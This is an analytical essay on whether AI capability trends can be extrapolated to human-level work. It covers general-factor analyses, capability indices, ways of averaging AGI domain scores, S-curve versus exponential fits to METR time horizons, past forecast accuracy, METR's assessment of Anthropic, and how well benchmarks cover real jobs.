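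Krakauer thinks the general factor is already weakening as laboratories specialise. Its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Both samples are very small, and he describes his results as provisional.

He also claims that, beneath the general factor, models gain one skill at the expense of another. When he subtracts the main component, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. But five tests contribute almost equally to that component, so what is left after subtracting it must roughly cancel out, and the average correlation should be about −1/4 whether or not any skills trade off. Competition mathematics and PhD-level science remain positively correlated, as do grade-school arithmetic and programming, which does suggest at least two kinds of ability.

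Even if a single cause lies behind the general factor, the factor describes only differences between the models tested. A test that every model fails produces no variation in scores, so it contributes nothing to the analysis. If all 19 of Krakauer's models had been unable to remember anything from one week to the next, the main component would still have captured 90% of the variation in scores. A strong general factor is therefore a reason to expect that the better of two models will also be better at a new task, but not that either of them can do it.

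### An index without a natural unit

Critics of capability indices object that the size of a gain on the index has no clear meaning. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Under this assumption, an improvement from 50% to 73% on a benchmark corresponds to about the same gain on the index as one from 88% to 95%. If the curves have different shapes on different benchmarks, the index may still rank the models correctly, but the distances between them are partly a product of the formula.

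There is a deeper problem even if the curves all have the same shape. Let *A* = e^*C* and *B* = e^*D*. The formula for the score then becomes

*A*^*α* / (*A*^*α* + *B*^*α*),

and it predicts exactly the same results as before. On the original scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is 0.49 and the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 0.56, so they are nearly equal. On the new scale, the later step is almost twice as large as the earlier one. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, because both fit every result equally well.

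The capability index has risen roughly in a straight line, whereas METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. Charts of the two measures mostly show the same progress in different units, because the horizon is roughly an exponential function of the index.

The tests also change as the models do. Benchmark builders want tests that distinguish between current models, and in recent years many of these tests have been about reasoning and code. If Epoch added several difficult coding benchmarks, a model that is especially good at coding could move up the index without changing. Part of an apparent acceleration could come from such a shift in the tests.

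Ho and colleagues reply that many uses of the scale don't need an intuitive unit, and they suggest measuring gaps against familiar models. For example, o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" ahead of GPT-4. They admit that this doesn't establish which tasks a system two jumps ahead of today's best could do.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each extra unit of capability on the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7. The unit therefore has a concrete meaning, but it measures success at answering benchmark questions. Doubling the odds of getting a mathematics question right is not obviously the same as doubling mathematical ability, or increasing it by a fixed amount.

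The most hopeful reply comes from the history of thermometers. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so the size of a degree on early thermometers depended on the liquid inside. Scientists gradually settled this by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together. AI researchers might do the same for capability, but they don't yet have a theory of it. Until they do, an index can rank models but can't show that AI is halfway to human ability or that one model was twice as big an advance as another.

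### An average can hide a zero

An index estimates a common quantity from whatever tests are available. Another approach is to list the abilities that matter, score each one and combine the scores. The method of combining them can then determine the result.

Suppose system A scores 60 on each of five abilities, and system B scores 100 on three and 0 on the other two. System C scores 100 on the same three as B and 10 on the other two. The arithmetic mean adds the five scores and divides by five, and the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root.

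| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 100, 100, 100, 10, 10 | 64 | 40 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean works when strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A company that can choose which tasks to give the system might well prefer B, since B is perfect at three kinds of work. The minimum works when a task needs every ability, because the weakest one limits performance. Testing any claim that AI can do everything a human can do requires something like the minimum, since a single missing ability makes the claim false.

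The geometric mean is a compromise, but it is very sensitive to scores near zero. C is only slightly better than B at two abilities, yet its geometric mean is 40 points higher. A score of zero can also mean that the test was too hard to detect a modest ability, in which case an easier test could greatly raise the system's overall score.

### The AGI score and its critics

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also borrows. The ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They adapt tests designed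 for people and give each domain a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage as an especially serious weakness.

Weighting the ten domains equally rewards breadth. A model with full marks in only mathematics and knowledge would score just 20%. But a system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store new memories would still score 90%. An employee who forgot each day's work by the next morning would be close to useless in many jobs, so that score could mislead someone into thinking the system is nearly an AGI.

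*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean for this reason. It proposes a score based on the whole family of generalised means,

((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The generalised mean with exponent *p* is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Combining the results over a range of *p* penalises systems with uneven abilities without making the score depend entirely on the weakest one. With this method, GPT-5's score drops to about 24%.

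Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. In their framework, only a score of 100% counts as AGI, and a system can average 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all agree at that point. The choice of average matters for scores below 100%, including the 27% and 57% that people are likely to plot and extend. A 30-point rise could come from filling the worst gaps or from improving what the system already did well, and these would have very different implications for when it might reach 100%.

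The choice of domains affects the score just as much. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten machine domains omit six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell, touch and control of movement, from a standard list of sixteen human abilities. Adding those six at equal weight would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 36% if it got zero on all of them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect reasoning and no sensory or motor ability would score 50%.

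These weightings are choices that depend on what someone wants to know, not discoveries about intelligence. Leaving out physical skills makes sense for studying office work but not nursing, and *everything a human can do* includes both.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for using well-established tests and for specifying whom the AI has to match. It finds the definition less clear about whether a system that performs well only when prompted qualifies. Kearns has a more basic doubt about whether a theory of human abilities applies to language models at all.

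### Profiles instead of totals

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep the scores separate. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domain scores are more informative than their total because they show what a system lacks. Krakauer similarly suggests that researchers study the dimensions of intelligence and focus less on a single general factor.

Researchers can also use a profile to predict whether a system will succeed at a new task. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked with Burnell on the three-factor study, has developed general scales for this with other colleagues. They rate each task by how much it demands of various abilities, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular subject. They estimate a system's level of each ability from how its success rate falls as the demand for that ability increases. They then compare the new task's demands with the system's profile to make a prediction.

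Scores on each ability can predict results that an average can't. Systems A and B both average 60, but B should succeed and A should fail on a new task that needs the first two abilities at a level of 80. On a task that needs the first and last abilities at a level of 50, A should succeed and B should fail.

Comparing a system's ability profile with a task's demands is a more promising basis for extrapolating across tasks than an overall index, because the prediction depends on what the new task involves. A failed prediction also gives more specific information. If a system fails at a task that it should manage based on its profile, researchers know that they have misjudged the task's demands or the system's abilities, or left out something the task needs.

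A profile of abilities covers only those that someone has thought to include, and its scales are reliable only over the range of demands that the tests cover. A forecaster would also have to rate the demands of real work, which is much less tidy than a benchmark question. Preparing a tax return, for example, takes arithmetic and legal knowledge, but it can also involve working out what to do when half the receipts are missing and the client's memory is vague.

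## Extending a capability curve into the future

Premise 5 of the extrapolation argument is that future AI capability can be predicted from past progress. Some published projections are now old enough to check, and progress was faster than most of them predicted. This is encouraging for people who expect the curves to keep rising, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict future capability from a curve.

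### Why an S-curve starts out looking exponential

An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, without limit. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts the same way but then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The simplest sigmoid, the logistic curve, has the form

*h* = *L* · *x* / (1 + *x*),

where *L* is the ceiling and *x* is a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. While *x* is small, *h* is almost exactly *L* · *x*, which is an exponential. The S-curve falls short of that exponential by the fraction *h*/*L*, so at 10% of its ceiling it is only 10% lower.

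With a doubling time of 207 days, as in METR's original trend, the gap opens like this:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Time left until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 10% | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9 years |
| 50% | 50% | none |

The midpoint of an S-curve is its inflection point, after which each year adds fewer minutes to the horizon than the year before. METR's estimates for individual systems are uncertain by far more than 10%, so the trend could be less than two years from that midpoint and still look like a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

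Percentage scores have to level off however fast AI improves, because they can't pass 100%. Suppose a system's odds of solving a problem quadruple every year, starting at 1 to 64. Its yearly scores are then about 1.5%, 6%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 94% and 98.5%. These scores form an S-shaped curve, even though the odds improve at a constant rate. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he underestimated how fast AI would improve because he had not fully appreciated that, under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

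METR's time horizon has no maximum, so the scale itself would not force it to level off.

### S-curves fitted to METR's data

Kwa and colleagues considered a sigmoid, but estimated that its inflection point was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to 15 of METR's leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They estimated that the inflection point, where the slowdown starts, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

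Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they measured errors. They fitted their sigmoid to the horizon in minutes, whereas METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. In a fit to minutes, a three-minute error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. On a logarithmic scale, the same error is a factor of about 90 for GPT-2, whose horizon is 2 seconds, but only 2% for GPT-5. Because Ge and colleagues used minutes, the newest few models determine most of the sigmoid's shape.

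On the data used for fitting, the sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimize errors in minutes and METR did not.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's horizons were around two hours in mid-2025, so this sigmoid implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Before the paper appeared, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a very wide margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours on a newer suite. Even the lower end of that estimate, 5 hours, is above the implied ceiling.

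Ge and colleagues' other model is more interesting. It divides a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = *γ*₁ · base · (1 + *γ*₂ · reasoning).

"Base" is what a model can do without working through a problem at length, and "reasoning" is the ability it gains from being trained to work through problems at length. Each follows its own S-curve. The two are multiplied because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning was projected to pass its inflection point in June 2026.

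They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. In between, growth continues but slows each time a component levels off. An observer who sees only the product can mistake a series of separate inventions for a single steady trend. On this view, extending METR's straight line means predicting that new inventions will always arrive in time to sustain the trend.

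The two-part model and METR's exponential make similar projections until about 3 July 2026, when the two-part model starts to level off, so earlier results can't distinguish between them, though they can show that both were too low. Starting from o3, METR's 207-day doubling trend reaches a time horizon of about 8 hours by July 2026, but in May METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more.

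There is no sign so far of the predicted levelling-off. METR's November assessment of Anthropic includes unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, finished training between July and October. The company's capability index was still climbing quickly. This is strong evidence against a plateau in 2026, but it is not a direct test of the fitted curve, because the index covers only one company and does not measure time horizons.

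An S-curve with a higher ceiling would still fit everything METR has measured. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their numerical predictions have been inaccurate, but nobody has refuted their point about inventions. They say that whether another invention as large as reasoning is coming depends on the technology and can't be determined from the curve.

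### Seven doublings to a workyear

A workyear of 2,000 hours is 125 times the 16 hours at which METR's suite stopped giving reliable readings. It takes almost exactly seven doublings to get from one to the other. The length of time this represents depends on which doubling time the forecaster uses:

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for the seven doublings | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
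| 89 days | METR's current suite, models since 2024 | 1.7 years | January 2028 |
| 4 months | The acceleration METR raised as a possibility in 2025 | 2.3 years | September 2028 |
| 129 days | *The Customer Is the Builder*, models since 2023 | 2.5 years | October 2028 |
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 3.9 years | April 2030 |

The 129-day figure comes from the same METR data as the others. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes its projections as an extrapolation, not a forecast of what software customers will do. All four dates refer to a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's.

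Forecast dates differ mostly because forecasters disagree about how far back to look. A forecaster who expects the faster growth since 2024 to continue gets a date more than two years earlier than one who expects a return to the long-run trend.

The starting point matters less. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, the date moves forward by one doubling, or three to seven months. But the uncertainty about a single model can be much larger. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or 11 months at the fastest rate in the table and just over two years at the slowest.

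A new model can also tempt people to change the slope. The forum post *over eight months of progress in two* considers what would happen if horizons doubled every month after Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported that the model completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, so the post puts its horizon at 40 hours or more. At that doubling rate, the horizon would reach a workyear in less than six months. The post stresses that all of its numbers are extremely uncertain and that Mythos might be an outlier.

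In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared Opus 4.6 with METR's trend line. The model was slightly above the line at 50% success, but well within the margin of error, and about on the line at 80%. The 80% results therefore didn't support steepening the curve on the basis of the 12-hour figure.

### What the error bands leave out

Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for their doubling time. METR's later figure of 89 days is far outside that interval, but the two results don't contradict each other. The interval measures how precisely the data from 2019 to 2025 determine the slope if that slope is constant, so it doesn't include the chance that growth will speed up or slow down.

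The bands also don't account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. When METR released its current suite, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that METR's estimates of the rate of progress rose sharply as a result. The original trend corresponds to growth of about 3.3 times a year. METR had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this. The bands also don't account for METR's scale making small gains look large between 2 and 30 minutes.

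The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. According to Todd, many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a system that can plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. If the next doubling takes four months, the seven doublings needed to reach a workyear would take 28 months if they all take equally long, 21 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 38 months if each is 10% longer.

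After the first two doublings, the earliest and latest of these three cases are each less than two weeks from the middle one, far too close for METR to tell them apart. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the formula has to break down at some point, though it might still be the best description of the next two years.

A statistical band can't account for a change in what drives the curve either. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, took up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing. A company that uses 1% of its computing budget for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to 50%. After that, it can only double the amount once more unless the whole budget grows.

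This is a sensible reason to expect a slowdown, and someone looking only at the chart would have missed it. The slowdown has not shown up so far at Anthropic, where METR believes a different cause has taken over.

### When the tests run out

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A four-year projection will usually extend past the point where its original benchmark saturates, so any long series has to link old benchmarks to new ones using models evaluated on both.

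Each join adds error. If every join could be off by half a doubling in either direction, and the errors are independent, four joins together would typically be off by one doubling. A constant bias is worse, because four joins that each overstate progress by half a doubling would together overstate it by two.

Saturation can also make progress appear to slow down and then speed up. Todd reports FrontierMath scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The odds of a correct answer rose from 2:3 to about 16:1, which is more than four and a half doublings. But later models can gain at most 6 points, so a chart of FrontierMath scores will be nearly flat in 2027 even if progress in mathematics doubles its pace. When researchers switch to a harder test, the line will start climbing again.

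A curve made by joining a series of benchmarks may leave out those on which every model scored zero for years. It then describes the tasks on which AI was improving at the time. Anyone who extends the curve assumes that once AI has little room left to improve on one kind of task, there will be another on which it improves about as fast.

### How past forecasts have done

In October 2026, Todd compared a range of AI forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, although the usual complaint about such forecasts is that they are hype. Some of the numbers come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he joined in August 2025. The panel includes AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events), so their forecasts can be compared.

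| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
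| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

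The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take years.

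This record is good evidence against assuming that rapid progress must soon return to a slower norm. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older trend. Extending the faster trend would have been more accurate.

The record of missed forecasts is weaker evidence about the next four years. It covers only 18 months, and the misses are not independent, because most of them happened for the same reason: models improved faster than expected. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. Long-range surveys offer little guidance either, since the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart.

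Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, has been among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation at Anthropic is the strongest recent evidence that progress is not slowing, although the public can check only a small part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives two ranges, which thezvi quotes. The first is a 95% confidence interval for growth in Anthropic's capability index, 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. The second is broader and is METR's judgement based on everything it saw. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving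 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times.

Over about eleven weeks, the investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed around 15 key staff. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the present acceleration. They attribute most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, putting the figure at roughly 80%, an estimate that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

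Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and did so.

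Even the full evidence left some questions open. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. Infobae lists two reasons METR gave for why the estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

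The public part of the data also fits more than one curve. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in slope, but not against this combination. If dprkay is right, part of last year's progress came from a step that won't necessarily repeat. This is only a forum comment, but it is another example of how hard it is to determine a curve's shape from a short series.

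The finding is awkward for premise 5 because someone who extended Anthropic's index in a straight line in October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the following year's progress. The forecast would have been wrong because the growth rate changed, which is also why extending a straight line into a plateau fails. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

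What happens next depends on the new cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping. She works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms, which let a company do more with the same compute. If overall progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth, algorithmic progress would have to triple. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
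2. Better algorithms take both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each. Doubling algorithmic progress through labour alone then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. The easiest improvements get used up sooner when research goes faster. To keep up the new pace, the boost from AI has to go on growing, and Cotra puts it at very roughly ten times by now.

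In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated a similar boost of about 12 times, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. The figure also depends heavily on the second step. If progress rose with the cube root of labour instead, the required boost would be 8 to 27 times even before the third step.

If better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner, progress could keep accelerating, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But the third step of her own argument counts against this, because when ideas become harder to find, a growing boost may only keep progress at its present rate. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, although its view of them changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic's index can't be used to tell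 acceleration from steady progress, since the two would look much the same for the first few months.

### Reasoning from difficulty instead of trends

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks people rely too much on trends. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, or does very badly, he would reason from their difficulty. Unusually for a critic of extrapolation, he believes it makes people expect too little of AI.

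He gives several examples of forecasters who imagined a better version of the AI of their time. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, so nobody could have extended a trend in those abilities.

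Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of tasks that language models could affect, counted 23% of those as worth automating, and applied the likely savings. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for better language models but not as a forecast of AI ten years later, because it leaves out tasks that today's systems can't do.

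His alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do everything people do mentally. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning what an adult knows takes about 10²⁴ operations. AI developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

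Evolution found such an algorithm, and Erdil calculates that its search took at most 10⁴⁵ operations. He guesses that AI researchers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, a thousandfold increase in operations by 2030 would cover three of the 15 powers, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% because the model could be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

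The calculation is easy to follow, but its inputs are very uncertain. Starting at 10²⁶ instead lowers the 20% to 16%, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁰ raises it to 30%. Treating every power of ten as equally likely is a way of expressing ignorance, and no one has evidence that algorithms are distributed that way. Extrapolating a trend gives a prediction for next year that can turn out wrong, but a 10% chance by 2030 will be hard to fault whatever happens.

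The method is better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient algorithm. This suggests that scientific reasoning will get there before perception and movement, the reverse of what many people would guess. The surprise in mathematics fits this prediction well. The researchers who said 2054 were judging a task that AI could not yet do, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

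Erdil's argument therefore supports the conclusion of the extrapolation argument more than it supports premise 5. It gives a reason to think machines could eventually match any human mental ability, but that reason is based on brains and computing power and depends very little on the rising curves. On a task where every system so far has scored zero, the curve is flat, and extending it gives zero for every future year.

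## Whether tested tasks resemble tasks at work

Extending a capability curve gives a forecast about tasks like those in the test. The forecast applies to work only if the tested tasks represent the ones people do in their jobs, which is premise 6 of the extrapolation argument. A test's coverage is how well its tasks represent the tasks a claim is about, so the same test can have good coverage for one claim and poor coverage for another. METR's suite is a reasonable sample of programming tasks that a program can check. It is a weaker sample of software engineering, and it has almost nothing to do with teaching or selling.

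Suppose a benchmark represents 40% of the tasks in some occupation, and a system succeeds at 90% of those. If nobody has tested it on the other 60%, its success rate across the whole occupation could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. Raising the benchmark score to 99% would shift this range to about 40% to nearly 100%, without narrowing it.

A benchmark obviously fails to cover a kind of work if it leaves that work out. It can also fail by including the work in a simplified form, such as a software bug with a report that already explains exactly what is wrong.

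### Why benchmarks use tidy tasks

Most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee points out. Tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Benchmark builders prefer tidy tasks because they have to give the same task to dozens of systems and score every attempt by the same rule. If a task involves phoning a supplier, someone has to play the supplier the same way each time. If two experts would grade a result differently, the score depends partly on who grades it. A task that a program can score in a second avoids these problems. Naam describes the outcome as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science.

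Cost has the same effect. Lee notes that METR pays human programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and timing three would cost at least $24,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part.

Lee expects these complications to matter more as models take on longer tasks. A month of work is hardly ever self-contained, though a one-hour bug fix may well be. Benchmark coverage is therefore likely to be worst for the long tasks that forecasters care about most. Employers also struggle to judge how well people do this kind of work, so benchmark builders have no agreed standard to copy.

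### METR's list of differences

METR has been open about how its tasks differ from real ones. Witkin quotes five systematic differences that Kwa and colleagues list in their paper:

- Automatic scoring: a program has to be able to score the result, which restricts its format and leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.
- No interaction with other agents: the system never has to coordinate or compete with anyone.
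- Lax resource constraints: few tasks require efficient use of something scarce.
- Unpunishing tasks: a single mistake seldom ruins an attempt, partly because harsher tasks would make human baselines more expensive to collect.
- Static environments: little changes unless the system changes it.

Repairing a company's live customer database differs from METR's tasks in several of these ways. Customers keep changing the data during the repair, a mistaken deletion may be permanent, and another team may have to agree to take the website down.

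Kwa and colleagues also broke the differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score every task that takes people a minute or longer. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

He has a point about how much real work the models of early 2025 could do. For a forecast, it matters more whether messiness lowers the rate of progress or only delays it by a fixed time. On the success curve of Claude Opus 4.5, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.41. If messiness lowers the chance of success on a task from 50% to 30%, the log-odds fall by 0.85, about as much as if the task were four times longer. At seven months per doubling, models would reach 50% on the messy version about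 14 months after they reached it on the clean one.

That delay stays constant only if the penalty for messiness does. Kwa and colleagues found no evidence of much slower progress on the messier half of their tasks, which suggests that it does. But even those tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, so the result can't show whether the delay stays constant for tasks with all the complications of real work.

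Witkin also points out that problems at work seldom have published answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families used in the time horizon study. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. By his count, about 60% of the 35 families carried some risk of contamination. METR has since revised its suite, so the proportion may have changed.

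### What experienced workers accept

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, is probably the broadest test of AI on ordinary work so far. Its tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to estimate how much time a language model would save on each task, and kept those with an estimated saving of at least 10%. The survey covers 6,648 of these tasks, all at least partly text-based.

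For each task, the team collected up to two concrete examples, 12,078 in all. Five of 41 language models attempted each example, producing more than 60,000 outputs. People with experience of the work judged whether the examples were realistic and representative, and the team discarded those that weren't. They also reported how long the task would take a person, and most answers were between one and ten hours.

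The workers then rated each output from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. Anything below 7 needs editing or redoing. The top three scores all mean that the manager could use the output as it is:

| Rating | Meaning | Share of outputs with at least this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

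These shares include old and small models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, counting a rating of 7 or more as a success.

This is evidence that language models can do useful work far from programming. Across occupational groups, success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The survey excluded purely physical activities, so the repair figure covers only the part of a technician's work that involves reading and writing.

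The filter probably makes the success rates higher than they would be for all text-based work, since it selects tasks that GPT-4 labeled as ones a model would help with. It may also have excluded some tasks that newer models do well. The workers also rated outputs without facing the consequences of using them. For example, a lawyer might accept a contract clause with a flaw that only becomes apparent two years later.

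Mertens and colleagues name GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), as the closest comparison to their work. GDPval covers only 44 US occupations, but its raters compare the models' outputs with finished work that people produced. The workers in the MIT survey instead had to imagine what an average colleague would have handed in. Workers who remembered only their best colleagues would give different ratings from those who remembered only their worst.

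The MIT team also extended the trend. They found that the failure rate, averaged over tasks from five minutes to 24 hours long, halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If this continues, leading models will produce minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of the surveyed tasks by 2030, depending on task length. The projection is 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality.

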